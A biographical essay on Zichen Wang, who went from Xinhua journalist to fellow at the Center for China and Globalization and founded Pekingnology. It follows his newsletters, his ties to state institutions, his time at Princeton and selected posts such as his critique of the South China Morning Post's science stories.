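# Zichen Wang: from Xinhua journalist to CCG fellow and author of Pekingnology

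## Xinhua and the founding of Pekingnology, 2011 to 2022

Zichen Wang (王子辰) is a Chinese writer and think-tank researcher in Beijing. Wang is his family name, which some sources put first. He founded and edits Pekingnology, an English-language newsletter that translates and explains Chinese policy debate for readers abroad. He started it in May 2020, while he was a correspondent for Xinhua, China's state news agency, and kept it when he left in October 2022 for the Center for China and Globalization (CCG), a Beijing think tank. The extra "n" in the newsletter's title distinguishes it from "Pekingology", the older word for the close reading of Chinese politics.

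Foreign diplomats, journalists and investors know Wang because the newsletter gives them party speeches, policy documents and scholars' papers in English, with notes, that they would otherwise have to read in Chinese. Scott Kennedy, who works on Chinese business at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, interviewed him in 2023 for the CSIS podcast episode *A New Generation of Chinese Intellectuals*. Its introduction calls Wang "a rising star amongst Chinese public intellectuals". The host of Sinica Podcast's *Sinica Unscripted* (2024) called the newsletter "amazing". Because hosts tend to praise their guests, these remarks are decent evidence of Wang's standing among China specialists but of little else. Nearly all the facts of his career come from Wang himself, either in his own words or through short biographies that he probably supplied.

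### Working for a state news agency

The Chinese government funds Xinhua directly, and the agency answers to the Communist Party. In February 2016 Xi Jinping told a forum on news and public opinion that media run by the party owe it their allegiance. *Telling Real News from Propaganda*, Jin Ding's early 2020 reader's guide to the Chinese press, describes how this works in newsrooms. The party's publicity department texts the heads of news organisations, telling them not to "hype" a certain subject, or to follow the department's own release if they publish anything at all. A formal memo follows the next day. Editors used to receive the memo too, but this stopped after too many of them leaked it to foreign media.

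On major subjects, local outlets wait to see what Xinhua, the newspaper People's Daily or the broadcaster CCTV will do. If Xinhua has released nothing, a local paper takes a risk by publishing. Misspelling a party leader's name can count as a political violation, and punishments range from suspending the responsible editor to shutting the publication. Ding writes mainly about the outlets that follow Xinhua, but the same arrangement shapes the position of a Xinhua reporter, because other newsrooms treat the agency's copy as the safe version. Ding also warns foreigners against assuming that every Chinese outlet is a propaganda organ, and recommends ten that have some journalistic value, a list that does not include Xinhua.

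On February 18, 2020, the US State Department designated Xinhua and four other outlets (CGTN, China Radio, China Daily and People's Daily) as operatives of the Chinese state, which put them under the same rules as foreign missions. A senior official said the decision would not restrict individual Chinese journalists. By May 9, according to an editor's note to Ding's guide, the US government had restricted the visas of Chinese journalists working in the country.

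Neither measure applied to Wang, who was in Brussels. But he launched Pekingnology that same month, and any Western reader who looked him up would have found that he worked for a designated organisation. On the newsletter's about page, he writes that the West was treating Chinese actors with increasing suspicion, especially those with a background in the state apparatus, and he presents the readership he won as remarkable for that reason.

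### Harbin, Jinan, Brussels, Beijing

Wang grew up in China and earned a bachelor's degree in July 2011 from Shandong Economic University, now part of Shandong University of Finance and Economics. He then worked at Xinhua for "over 11 years" before leaving in October 2022, so he must have joined within about three months of graduating.

ChinaFile, an online magazine about China to which Wang contributes, lists his postings as Harbin, Jinan, Brussels and Beijing. The Wire China's *Wang Zichen on Bridging the Understanding Gap Between the U.S. and China* (2024) places him in Heilongjiang and Shandong, whose capitals are Harbin and Jinan. The accounts agree, but if both rest on what Wang told the editors, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate.

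Only the Brussels posting can be dated even roughly. Wang spent 29 months there covering the European Union and was there in May 2020, so he arrived no earlier than January 2018 and left no later than the autumn of 2022. If ChinaFile's list is chronological, the provincial postings came first, and he spent most of his first six years or more at Xinhua in Harbin and Jinan.

It is much harder to say what he reported in those years, because the biographies list cities but not stories. CSIS says he received "many internal awards from Xinhua and the Chinese authorities" but doesn't name the awards or the work that earned them. The awards suggest he was an employee in good standing, which is relevant to how his superiors viewed the newsletter.

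### What the early newsletter did

Two long posts from February 2021 show Wang's method. In each, Wang, who calls himself "your Pekingnologist", translates at length a Chinese text that few foreigners would have read, interrupting to explain it.

The first, Pekingnology's *Who Really Owns Huawei?*, concerns the Chinese telecoms company's claim that its employees own it. In April 2019, Christopher Balding, then at Fulbright University Vietnam, and Donald Clarke of George Washington University Law School disputed this claim in a widely covered article. A holding company owns all of Huawei's main operating company. A trade union committee holds 98.99% of the holding company, and the founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds the remaining 1.01%. The employees have "virtual shares", which Balding and Clarke did not regard as real shares. Given how close Chinese trade unions are to the government, the two men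 thought it reasonable to suppose that the state controlled Huawei, or even owned it.

Wang had hoped for a reply from a third party, and he found one on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. It was a paper by Wang Jun, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, from a book published in January 2020. Wang Jun explains historically why the union committee became a vehicle for holding shares. When state firms began giving shares to their workers in the 1980s, some handed out state assets for nothing and others let the shares trade illegally. From the early 1990s, the authorities restricted direct, scattered shareholding and had employees hold their shares through a collective body, often one tied to the union, and Huawei grew under those rules.

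According to Wang Jun, a commission of 115 employee representatives makes the decisions at Huawei. The shareholding employees, who numbered more than 96,000 at the end of 2018, elect the commission for five years, with one vote per share. The commission approves profit distributions and capital increases, and it can elect directors. The formal shareholders' meeting then confirms its decisions. Ren holds a veto over some matters. Wang Jun classes the virtual shares as an "extraordinary common stock" because they carry a say in decisions and a claim on profits and residual property. He also argues that Chinese rules separate shares held through a union from the union's own assets, which would stop higher-level unions from interfering.

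It is a serious legal argument, and it weakens the step from "a union committee holds the shares" to "the state owns the company". But its evidence about practice is weak. Wang Jun relies on Huawei's annual reports and on company representatives' description of an internal charter to explain how the commission works and how far Ren's veto goes, so the paper offers little to persuade someone who distrusts Huawei's disclosures.

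Wang published his roughly 10,000-word English version without the author's knowledge or permission. He admitted that he might be violating copyright and wrote that he would take his chances. He stated, partly in capital letters, that the newsletter was personal and unpaid, that it did not represent Xinhua "let alone the Chinese government", and that he had not coordinated with anyone. He said he wanted to add "balance" to the dominant international account of Huawei.

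Balding appears to have replied on his personal website soon afterwards. Wang reproduced the reply in full in Pekingnology's *Prof. Balding has (apparently) responded to this newsletter on Huawei* and objected that it ignored the historical and legal background. Balding concluded that "it makes absolutely no difference who legally owns the company", because the Communist Party controls everything in China. The two sides were by now arguing about different things, since a paper on shareholding law can't refute a claim about political control. But if only political control matters, the long 2019 argument about union committees was irrelevant from the start.

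Wang writes in Pekingnology's *An offline event with a group of foreign diplomats on Huawei* that the exchange led a foreign diplomat to contact him. He then contacted Wang Jun, and a two-hour meeting on Huawei with a group of foreign diplomats took place in Beijing on May 13, 2021. Access to such readers was unusual for a side project that was nine months old in February and a year old in May.

The second post, Pekingnology's *The "Spirit" of the 5th Plenum*, went out on February 26 and is closer to Wang's work at Xinhua. Each year's full meeting of the party's Central Committee produces a "spirit" that officials must then study. Foreigners tend to skip this material as ritual, but Wang argued that anyone with business before a ministry would benefit from knowing its vocabulary. The leading officials of the Ministry of Commerce had gathered to study these exact phrases six days earlier.

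He worked from Xinhua's report of a speech that Xi gave on January 11 to provincial and ministerial leaders at the Central Party School. He gave the Chinese passage, then an English one, then his own explanation. The "new development stage" meant the thirty years or so from 2021 to 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. Wang wrote that the stage was new because China remained underdeveloped, "but not that underdeveloped", an explanation he called perhaps oversimplistic. Some of his notes explained single characters. He noted that deputy ministers were not included because the Chinese word for "major" in the title of the leaders' class excluded them. He singled out "common prosperity", the idea of narrowing the gap between rich and poor, because one sentence in the meeting's communiqué promised more tangible progress on it, and he listed the times Xi had used the phrase since.

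He once told readers that Xinhua's English report was not a full translation of its Chinese one. A Xinhua journalist was using his own time and an American platform to fill in what Xinhua's English service had left out. This is probably the simplest explanation of why the newsletter found an audience.

The glosses are not neutral, though. Wang wrote that China had sacrificed its defence budget to economic growth for years and that Beijing was now "righting this wrong". He cited Beijing's stated commitment to openness to counter reports in the Financial Times and Bloomberg that China was turning inward. The post is much more useful for understanding what the party meant than for judging whether to believe it.

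### The Bloomberg profile

In March 2021 Bloomberg included Wang in a story, also carried by The Japan Times, about "patriotic upstarts" whom the authorities were allowing to flourish while pressing Jack Ma's Alibaba to give up its media holdings. It focused on Ren Yi, a Harvard-educated blogger from a prominent party family who writes as Chairman Rabbit and had more than two million followers. Wang came last, with some 1,600 subscribers. That number understates his reach, since his subscribers included diplomats in Beijing, journalists and investors, but he was a minor figure compared with the others in the story.

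The profile states Wang's motive more bluntly than the newsletter's disclaimers do. He was so dismayed by Western journalists' coverage of China that he decided to publish his own. He said the response proved the value of "telling a Chinese story from a Chinese perspective". His phrase echoes Xi's demand, reported a few paragraphs earlier in the same article, that media workers and academics do better at "telling China's stories to the world".

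Wang named two models, Bill Bishop and Hu Xijin. Bishop, an American China-watcher and investor in Substack, the platform Wang used for his newsletter, had shown him that commentary on China could make money, though Pekingnology made none at that point. Hu, then editor-in-chief of the Communist Party-backed newspaper Global Times, had been among the first to defend China on Twitter. Wang told Bloomberg, "I love my country deeply," and his newsletter broadly combined Bishop's format with some of Hu's purpose.

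He also insisted that Pekingnology was "a one-man shop" with "no outside help, intervention or guidance". That is slightly overstated, since the Huawei post thanks Zhiyao Ma for help with a diagram. But the early posts read like the work of one tired person. The plenum post dates the meeting to November 2020 in one paragraph and to the end of October in another, and it has spelling mistakes that a news agency's copy desk would have caught. This evidence makes a staffed operation unlikely, though it doesn't rule out guidance from above.

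### Did Xinhua approve?

Wang told Bloomberg in 2021 that his bosses had given a tacit nod to Pekingnology, his side project, according to The Japan Times. On the newsletter's current about page, he writes that it "was started from scratch within China's state apparatus without official approval".

The two statements can both be true. Superiors presumably give tacit approval because it leaves no document and they can withdraw or deny it. The statements may also refer to different times, since Wang could have begun in May 2020 without asking anyone and learned by March 2021 that his bosses did not mind.

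The two accounts still differ in emphasis, and each suited its audience. In March 2021 Wang worked for Xinhua and was talking to an American news organisation. Saying that his superiors knew nothing, or disapproved, might have caused trouble for him and for them. China had also just begun to require a licence of bloggers and social media users who posted about current events. Wang wrote the about page for foreign subscribers after he had left Xinhua, and it lists the lack of approval among the things that make the newsletter "unique". Neither account is corroborated, since Bloomberg quoted nobody at Xinhua about it. Most likely, the agency did not commission the newsletter, but people there knew about it and let it run, which is a less rebellious start than the about page alone might suggest.

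Xinhua's toleration of Pekingnology raises the question of what the agency gained from it. Sean Haines, writing as Whipling (2025), addressed that question about state-media journalists in general in *How Chinese state media are quietly targeting "elites" via Substack*. Drawing on a series of articles from within the Chinese media industry, Haines reported that state media had identified Substack newsletters as a way to sway Western "elites", and that in celebrating their success they exposed several journalists' newsletters that claimed to be independent. The charge concerns a general practice and is not a finding about Pekingnology, whose author had left Xinhua almost three years earlier.

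In 2021, Wang denied receiving help, intervention or guidance. Even if that is entirely accurate, a newsletter can still be useful to a state news agency if its author already shares the agency's aims. Wang told Bloomberg that the purpose of "people in my profession" was to have China understood in its own intended meaning. With that purpose, he would not have needed instructions to translate a defence of Huawei's ownership structure.

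Wang sent his readers some material that a propaganda office would have had little reason to circulate, which counts in his favour. He sent Balding's rebuttal to his whole list, including the line about the party controlling everything. On August 23, 2022, about two months before he left Xinhua, Pekingnology carried a post on an internal memo by Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, under the headline "Ren Zhengfei sends chill down Huawei & economy". According to the subtitle, Ren warned that Huawei's survival was at stake in a global recession. Eighteen months earlier, Wang had introduced the company to his readers by defending its ownership structure.

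## The move to CCG and the growth of the newsletters, 2022 to 2024

In October 2022 Wang left Xinhua for CCG, where he became a research fellow and took charge of communications with foreign audiences. Around the end of July, he had told readers in Pekingnology's *Chinese thinktank calls for restoring ppl-to-ppl exchanges ASAP* that he had never been to CCG or met its president, Wang Huiyao, though he had "always respected their efforts to bridge the world and China". The post's approximate date is based on its references to the Indonesian president's recent trip to Beijing and Nancy Pelosi's possible trip to Taiwan.

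Wang records the move on his newsletter's about page without explaining it, but the July post suggests what attracted him to CCG. Most of it is his translation of an interview that Wang Huiyao gave to Beijing Daily, the newspaper of the city's party committee, after a month abroad. A CCG delegation had held more than 70 meetings and events in Asia, Europe and the United States. Wang Huiyao thought that think tanks should listen to foreigners' misunderstandings about China and clear them up. He wanted China's voice to offset negative reports in the Western media, and he wanted more foreigners, even prejudiced ones, to visit the country, including Xinjiang. In 2021, Wang Zichen had given Bloomberg similar reasons for writing Pekingnology.

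According to the newsletter's about page, Wang brought Pekingnology with him under an agreement with CCG and remains its editor, and CCG "takes no position on issues raised here". He doesn't say who owns the title and the subscriber list, whether CCG can refuse a post, or what would happen if he left. The disclaimer probably protects CCG as much as Wang, since it lets the think tank host an awkward post without having to defend it. The newsletter was an unpaid hobby while he was at Xinhua, but at CCG he has colleagues who help write it.

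### CCG and the Communist Party

Wang Huiyao and Mable Lu Miao founded CCG in 2008 and still run it, he as president and she as secretary-general. He studied in China, Canada and Britain, and in 2015 Premier Li Keqiang appointed him a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. The Economist has called him something of a go-between for ministries, Chinese entrepreneurs and foreign embassies.

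Wang writes that CCG gets no money from the state budget. Companies and individuals give it donations and grants, and it charges fees for research, training, publishing and events. It sells those services to public and private clients, so some of its income may still come from government bodies. The UN's Economic and Social Council has granted CCG special consultative status as a non-governmental organisation, which lets it attend council meetings and submit statements. This status is weak evidence of independence, because organisations close to their governments also hold it.

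Arguments that CCG was not independent drew wide attention in March 2023, five months after Wang joined, when the American news company Semafor announced a platform for business leaders with CCG as its partner. According to Axios' *Semafor's China problem* (2023), CCG stated on its website in October 2015 that a committee of the Western Returned Scholars Association had helped to start the think tank. That association is directed by the party's United Front Work Department, which works to build support for the party and marginalise dissent in China and abroad. Alex Joske, an Australian specialist on the department, wrote in 2018 that Wang Huiyao was one of its advisers and belonged to several united front groups.

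The complaint was also about disclosure. Wang Huiyao had listed the adviser's post in his Chinese biography on CCG's website but not in the English one. He deleted the Chinese mention after Foreign Policy reported it in 2018, and that year he also dropped out of a Washington panel on the department's work. Fox News recalled a similar episode from March 2022, when The New York Times ran his op-ed and identified him only as head of a "nongovernmental think tank". After complaints on social media, the paper added that he advised the Chinese government.

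CCG says it also serves as a talent research facility for a coordination group under the party's Central Committee. It also describes itself as a founding member of a think-tank alliance that the Ministry of Finance set up to study the United States, and as a member of another alliance, on the Belt and Road Initiative, that the party's International Department coordinates.

A CCG spokesperson told Axios that two individuals had founded the think tank and that the scholars' association had never led, overseen or financed it. The spokesperson said staff had described its origins "incorrectly" in 2015 because they were trying to keep a private think tank alive in a "formidable institutional environment" and had claimed the most plausible link they could find to an established organisation. CCG published the same defence on March 30, 2023 in CCG Update, its institutional newsletter, which Wang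 edits. Answering foreign doubts about CCG was now part of his job, whether or not he drafted this reply.

The explanation is believable, since private think tanks in China need political protection and claiming a connection is an easy way to get it. But it amounts to an admission that CCG gave a false account of its founding when that was useful, and it doesn't explain why the adviser's post appeared in one language and not the other. The critics' evidence also has a gap, because it consists of affiliations and doesn't show a party body telling CCG what to publish. The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank that Beijing sanctioned in 2021 and that has little reason to flatter CCG, described CCG in May 2024 as "private, without official governmental affiliation".

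CCG is probably best understood as a private organisation whose usefulness to foreigners depends on official goodwill. Under the Semafor deal, for example, CCG was to secure the approvals and invite the Chinese speakers, and Semafor was to pay it for doing so. Semafor's chief executive, Justin Smith, wrote that his company was under no illusion that local groups operate independently of the party.

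Nationalists inside China have attacked CCG from the opposite direction. In 2020 they vilified Wang Huiyao for supporting draft rules that would have made it easier for foreigners to settle permanently. In 2021 scholars at a CCG event criticised China's external propaganda for copying the domestic kind. Online nationalists attacked the speakers, and posts about the event began to disappear. CCG was abused again in October 2025 for praising a new visa for young science graduates. On residency and visas CCG was defending the government's own proposals, so we can infer little from those attacks about its distance from the state. The 2021 event is better evidence that CCG will sometimes host criticism even when it suffers for doing so. Zichen Wang had by then spent a year addressing that criticism in practice through his annotated translations.

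### Three newsletters

Besides Pekingnology and CCG Update, Wang edits The East is Read, whose title puns on the Maoist anthem "The East Is Red". It publishes frequent briefings drawn mostly from mainland Chinese sources, under the same disclaimer that CCG takes no position. *Zichen Wang*, a biography on the website of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, credits him with founding it. If that is right, he most likely launched it after he arrived in October 2022 and by July 2023, when Yuxuan Jia became its associate editor. Jia had joined CCG straight from Beijing Foreign Studies University, and Wang calls her role in the two CCG newsletters "instrumental".

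The newsletters nominally have separate purposes. The East is Read regularly publishes translated articles, speeches and documents. CCG Update carries institutional news. It replaced the think tank's older English bulletin, according to Newsletterly's directory entry *CCG Update*. Wang uses Pekingnology for whatever he finds most interesting, including his own opinions. The East is Read invites readers to get in touch for "bespoke advice and research", so it also advertises the services that help fund CCG.

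In practice, Pekingnology and CCG Update share material. On March 27, 2024, Pekingnology published *Graham Allison's speech at CCG*, by two of Wang's colleagues (Zhang and Jia, 2024), and CCG Update cross-posted it. Allison, a former dean of the Harvard Kennedy School, is known for the "Thucydides Trap", the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. The post was timely because Xi Jinping had met a group of American business people and academics that day and said the trap was not inevitable. It also had CCG staff writing about CCG's own guest, so CCG gets publicity from Pekingnology even if it takes no position on what the newsletter publishes.

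Wang's own comment is sharper. In May 2024 Charlie Parton, a former British diplomat who had spent 22 years working in China, published an unflattering opinion of Allison. Wang, who calls Parton an impressive China watcher, took up the subject on May 17. In the subtitle of *Xi Jinping on the Thucydides Trap*, Wang (2024) describes Beijing's engagement with Allison as "frankly, damage control". Wang's employer had hosted Allison eight weeks earlier, and it's hard to imagine Xinhua printing such a blunt description of the leadership's courtship of him. Wang notes that Bloomberg referred to the piece two years later, in its live coverage of a meeting between Xi and Donald Trump.

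### The students at Dulles

Translation remained the core of the work. *How U.S. Customs shattered Chinese female PhD students' American Dream* (Wang, 2024), a post from January 2024, is a full English version of an article that China Science Daily had posted on WeChat on January 5. Wang added a headline, a subtitle and a short note, but no argument. In the note, he tells readers that the newspaper belongs to the media arm of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences.

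The article follows a doctoral student in biology, whom it calls by the pseudonym Meng Fei. She landed in Washington on December 19, 2023, three weeks after renewing her visa. By her account, officers at Dulles airport questioned her, held her for eight hours in what the students call the "little dark room", searched her, and then kept her alone for another 12 hours. They told her to pay $3,700 for the flight home. She signed a statement that she was not allowed to read, and learned only afterwards that it came with a five-year ban on returning.

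On her way home Meng found others with similar stories, and eventually 11 of them were in a WeChat group. She made a spreadsheet to look for a common cause, and ten women filled it in. They came from leading Chinese universities and worked in fields as different as German and materials chemistry. One had held a scholarship from the state-run China Scholarship Council. None of those sent home reported doing confidential research. Some said officers had altered their interview records. One student could not explain how references to a Chinese talent programme and visits to military-industrial units got into the record.

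Other news organisations later confirmed the main points. On January 30, *China's ambassador to the U.S. accuses immigration officers of harassing Chinese students* (2024), an Associated Press story in Fortune, reported that China had formally protested and that its ambassador claimed dozens of students had been treated the same way. VOA, citing The Guardian, reported that officers at Dulles had turned back a Yale doctoral student and imposed a five-year ban. A March 1 report in Science, excerpted in LexisNexis' *CBP Sending Chinese Graduate Students Home* (2024), counted more than a dozen affected graduate students, some with five-year bans, and described the reason as "unclear". Pekingnology's readers had probably known about the matter for weeks by then.

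The article's explanations are much weaker than its facts. The students suspected sex discrimination because everyone they knew of was a woman. But they had found one another through a chat group, which would tend to be made up of women if it spread by word of mouth among women. They also guessed that officers were rushing to meet year-end quotas, but the article's only evidence for this is the timing. It doesn't quote US Customs. Wang repeated "all female" in his subtitle and added no notes to the rest, even where one would have been easy. For example, the article says that Trump signed the order restricting some Chinese students' visas on June 3, 2020, but he signed it on May 29.

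The post contains no reporting by Wang, and his only comment is in the headline. China Science Daily's headline was about a sudden deportation and a nightmarish 50 hours. In his, Wang blamed US Customs and mourned the American dream, an image that was already in the text and better suited to American readers. He had heavily annotated his 2021 plenum post, but he trusted this story to work without commentary. The lack of commentary makes it easy to forget that the account comes from one side.

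### Counting subscribers

Pekingnology had about 1,600 subscribers when Bloomberg profiled Wang in March 2021. By late 2023 it had nearly 12,000 subscribers and had drawn more than a million views that year, according to the biography that accompanies his CSIS interview. *Zichen Wang*, an undated biography from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, puts the number of subscribers at nearly 20,000. It describes him as a student at Princeton, which places it between July 2024 and the summer of 2025.

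The East is Read grew more slowly, from 10,000 subscribers in the CSIS biography to 11,000 in the FPRI one. It gained about a tenth, while Pekingnology gained about two thirds. One possible reason is that readers wanted Wang's selection and opinions more than a larger supply of translations. The two lists presumably overlap, so adding them together would count some readers twice. The later figures are probably Wang's own, though they rise at a believable rate.

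Wang now claims that Pekingnology has the largest subscriber base, and "the greatest influence", among overseas readers of any English-language newsletter based in mainland China. Bruegel's biography of him more modestly calls Pekingnology and The East is Read two of the most-subscribed newsletters of this kind. The claim about size could well be true, because the category is small. It excludes Bill Bishop's Sinocism, one of Wang's original models, which is written outside China and advertises a community of nearly 100,000. The claim about influence is harder to check, and Wang is its only source.

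### Recognition

In the autumn of 2023, Wang visited the United States on the State Department's International Visitor Leadership Program. It was his first visit to the country, according to CSIS, though he had by then been explaining US-China relations to Americans for three years. American embassies choose the participants, who can't apply, so the invitation is decent evidence that US diplomats thought him worth knowing despite his years at Xinhua.

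In April 2024, the China-Britain Business Council, a trade body, included Pekingnology in its list *10 essential China newsletters*. On his about page, Wang says the council recommended it as "No.2" of ten. It does appear second, but the list has no stated ranking. The entry also calls Wang "a senior Xinhua reporter", although he had left Xinhua 18 months earlier.

Wang discussed China's annual parliamentary session on a Bruegel podcast in March 2024, and The Wire China published its interview with him on May 26. His author page on the Australian opinion site Pearls and Irritations, *Zichen Wang* (2024), lists him as a Salzburg Global Fellow from 2024. In July he was the first guest in Sinica Podcast's unscripted series, where he talked about the party's coming Third Plenum and Got China, a new show he was making with Liu Yang and Jiang Jiang. He was about to leave for a year at Princeton.

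Wikipedia's *Draft:Zichen Wang* quotes a January 9, 2024 essay by Geremie Barmé, the Australian sinologist who edits China Heritage. Barmé places Wang in a "hallowed tradition" of canny authors who "write between the lines" to convey "uncomfortable truths within the boundaries of permitted speech". The draft is plainly promotional and probably quotes the kindest lines. A Wikipedia reviewer declined it in May 2025 because its references did not show enough independent coverage of Wang.

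Barmé's view of the setting is darker. A May 8 chapter of China Heritage's *Xi Jinping's Empire of Tedium* (2024), on scholars caught between global academia and the party-state, describes CCG as addressing foreigners from the "nooks and crannies" of China's Velvet Prison. "Velvet Prison" was the Hungarian dissident Miklós Haraszti's phrase for the comfortable, largely self-imposed censorship of artists under late socialism. The two judgements are compatible, because only a writer inside such a prison needs to write between the lines. But a determined reader can find dissent in almost any text. Wang's remark about damage control, and the gloomy Huawei memo he sent out while still at Xinhua, fit Barmé's description fairly well. The Dulles translation doesn't, because its complaint against the United States is explicit and the Chinese government was soon making it too.

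## Princeton and the return to Beijing, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024 Wang took a year's leave from CCG to study for a mid-career Master in Public Policy at Princeton. Six months earlier he had published accounts by other Chinese students who had been sent home from Dulles airport.

He explained the choice in *Zichen Wang's Exit Interview From America* (2025), an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast that Joe Weisenthal and Tracy Alloway recorded on June 5, 2025, as he was about to go home. After thirteen years of work he wanted another degree, and the United States was the obvious place to get it because he wrote about US-China relations. Money also mattered, and Princeton's policy school covered his tuition and healthcare and paid him a living stipend. He turned down offers from Britain and Singapore.

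### Pekingnology from New Jersey

The newsletter continued and often covered the trade war. When tariffs rose in April 2025, Pekingnology published a post by Ren Yi, the blogger at the centre of Bloomberg's 2021 story, on six ways Beijing might retaliate. Three days later Wang compiled five economists' public advice to the Chinese government. On May 1 he reported that social media accounts linked to the government seemed to be preparing the public for negotiations. Chinese and US officials met in Geneva nine days later.

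Living in America also made it easier for American organisations to invite him. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations interviewed him on February 28 about the mixed signals the two governments were sending. In May, a month after Trump announced his "Liberation Day" tariffs, the Asia Society Policy Institute released *Zichen Wang on the Evolving U.S.-China Relations*, a podcast episode in which Wang discussed the relationship with Rorry Daniels. Both organisations introduced him by his CCG post, so American audiences heard him as a commentator from Beijing even though he was living in New Jersey.

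### Two accounts of one phone call

On January 24, 2025, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke by phone with Marco Rubio, the new US secretary of state. According to Reuters' *US top diplomat Rubio, China's Wang speak in first phone call*, it was the first publicly disclosed contact between an official of the second Trump administration and a Chinese counterpart. Each government published its own summary of the call. Zichen Wang compared the two summaries in a post republished by Pearls and Irritations as *1st call between Marco Rubio and Wang Yi*, and predicted that neither ministry would like his comparison.

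The State Department mistakenly called Wang Yi director of the party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. Xi Jinping is the director, and Wang Yi runs only the commission's office. The department had repeatedly made the same mistake under Antony Blinken, Rubio's predecessor, so Zichen Wang told readers not to make a fuss about Rubio.

The Chinese readout interested him more. He explained that such documents usually give 85 or 90% of their space to the Chinese official's words and the rest to whatever the foreigner said that suits Beijing. On Taiwan, the drafters normally stop after reporting that the other side does not support independence. This time they added that Rubio hoped for a peaceful resolution acceptable to both sides of the strait.

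Wang thought this was an oversight. It broke with precedent and was hard to reconcile with Beijing's refusal to rule out force. Chinese diplomats also object when Washington ties its one-China policy to a peaceful outcome, and Wang quoted one such objection in June 2023.

The point about precedent is useful, but the idea that the sentence was an oversight is a guess. Officials presumably check anything about Taiwan carefully, and they may have kept the sentence to make Rubio look conciliatory. The American readout contained neither remark about Taiwan and stressed Rubio's "serious concern" about Chinese coercion.

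The post is weak evidence of dissent, because Wang was criticizing the foreign ministry for being too lax by Beijing's own rules. Still, it took some courage for an employee of a Beijing think tank to tell the ministry that it had made a mistake on its most sensitive subject.

He was more sympathetic to the ministry's choice of words in another case. Wang Yi had used a Chinese phrase that a teacher might use to tell a student to behave, and the ministry translated it as "act accordingly". Zichen Wang told the Associated Press that the vagueness was intentional because it delivered a warning with the courtesy that diplomacy needs.

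### Nine science stories

On April 5, 2025, Wang criticised the South China Morning Post (SCMP), Hong Kong's leading English-language newspaper, in the Pekingnology article *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post*. He wrote that he normally avoided criticising journalists who covered China because their work was already hard enough, and he called the SCMP the most essential global source of news on the country. He objected to one kind of story, which relied on a single paper in a Chinese journal, often gave it a military angle and rarely quoted an outside expert.

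Few foreign readers could check these stories, because the newspaper didn't link to the papers, which were in a Chinese subscription database. Wang found the papers behind nine stories from the previous year and uploaded them. He set the newspaper's headlines and opening paragraphs beside the papers' own titles, abstracts and test results. He named no reporters and asked the newspaper not to fire anyone.

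His main example was a March 2025 story about a Chinese deep-sea cable cutter that "could reset the world order". The story emphasised the pressure at 4,000 metres, but the engineers had tested their device in a water tank. Their paper appeared in a journal that promises decisions within five working days and charges authors to publish. The paper had attracted little notice for about a month before the SCMP wrote that "China" had unveiled the device. An analyst at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, then took the "very public unveiling" as a strategic message from Beijing.

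The worst of the nine stories was about whether a giant whirlpool had caught the USS Connecticut, an American nuclear submarine damaged in the South China Sea on October 2, 2021. Chinese ships and drones had finished studying the whirlpool on September 21, but the story placed their work "around the same time" as the accident. The scientists had announced the project in 2018, and one of them had presented it at a livestreamed conference in 2023, yet the story described the research as declassified by Beijing.

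Another story said researchers had installed an Nvidia module in a hypersonic aircraft, when they had only used it to speed up a model of an engine. A third presented a fabric developed largely at a university's textile school as China's answer to cracks in the F-22's stealth coating. Wang was less critical of a story about quantum computers and encryption, calling it one of the "lesser offenders".

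His own technical reading had mistakes. He mocked the cable cutter for having a fuel tank the size of a Coca-Cola bottle, but the cutter is electric, and the Chinese text he quoted refers to the volume of oil inside it. He also said that a paper on detecting drones with Starlink signals was aimed at something completely different from stealth aircraft, but the abstract he reproduced lists "anti-stealth" as a feature of the method.

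Wang couldn't find the source of another claim, that Chinese scientists had increased the F-22's radar signature 60,000 times. The number probably comes from the newspaper's own comparison, since six square metres is 60,000 times the one square centimetre it gave for the F-22. This supports Wang's criticism, because the research paper never mentions the F-22 and reports only simulations. The stories are still flawed despite his mistakes, and his comparisons are convincing without his sarcasm.

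The SCMP does not appear to have replied publicly, but it had corrected two such stories before the review. One, in January 2024, linked a Chinese military laboratory to the technology company Baidu, whose shares fell 11.5% in a day. Wang published a rebuttal overnight, and the next afternoon the newspaper issued a correction saying that the laboratory had only tested its system on Baidu's model. Given the timing, Wang's post may have helped prompt the correction, but he doesn't show that it did.

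The review served the purpose Wang had described to Bloomberg in 2021, correcting foreign journalism about China, but it did so by arguing that Chinese research was less impressive than the headlines claimed. He cited a government survey in which only 3.9% of universities' invention patents reached industrial use, and added that people are often skeptical of such official numbers. His argument makes China look less threatening but also less accomplished. In June 2026, Pekingnology still listed the review among its four most popular posts.

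### The exit interview

When Wang recorded the Odd Lots interview in June 2025, the State Department had just announced that it would aggressively revoke Chinese students' visas. He said he had always been 80 or 90% sure he would go home, mainly for personal reasons. He had turned down American job offers. Staying another year would have meant working under a scheme tied to his student visa, and he thought the announcement also put people on that scheme at risk.

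Wang said that he had felt welcome at Princeton, but that most Chinese students were probably too scared to speak up. He said the announcement was so broad that they could not tell who would be in trouble. Wang, who had spent eleven years in Chinese state media, was also careful about what he said because of the American government. When Alloway asked whether Princeton was advising students about visas, he paused to find an answer that would not put the university "in jeopardy", given what had happened at Harvard.

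He argued that foreign graduate students help to produce American research during their long periods in laboratories, and don't simply take knowledge home. Weisenthal asked why lawmakers should not worry about training a rival's future leaders, including in AI. Wang replied that Americans would benefit in a crisis from being able to call people who knew what the Chinese were thinking. That is a good argument for admitting students to policy schools like his, but it doesn't address the worry about sensitive technology.

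Wang said American policy schools benefit from full-time students, former officials on the faculty and many foreigners in the classroom. More than half his class came from abroad. Chinese programmes are often part-time in practice, he said, because rigid personnel rules make it hard for officials to leave work for a year. He admitted that he had never attended a Chinese policy school.

Alloway asked Wang what nice things he would say about America back in China. He mentioned the arguments on campus, where some professors feared for the rule of law and other people sympathised with the Republican agenda. He also praised American generosity, because private donations had funded his degree, and doubted that any other country could afford to do the same.

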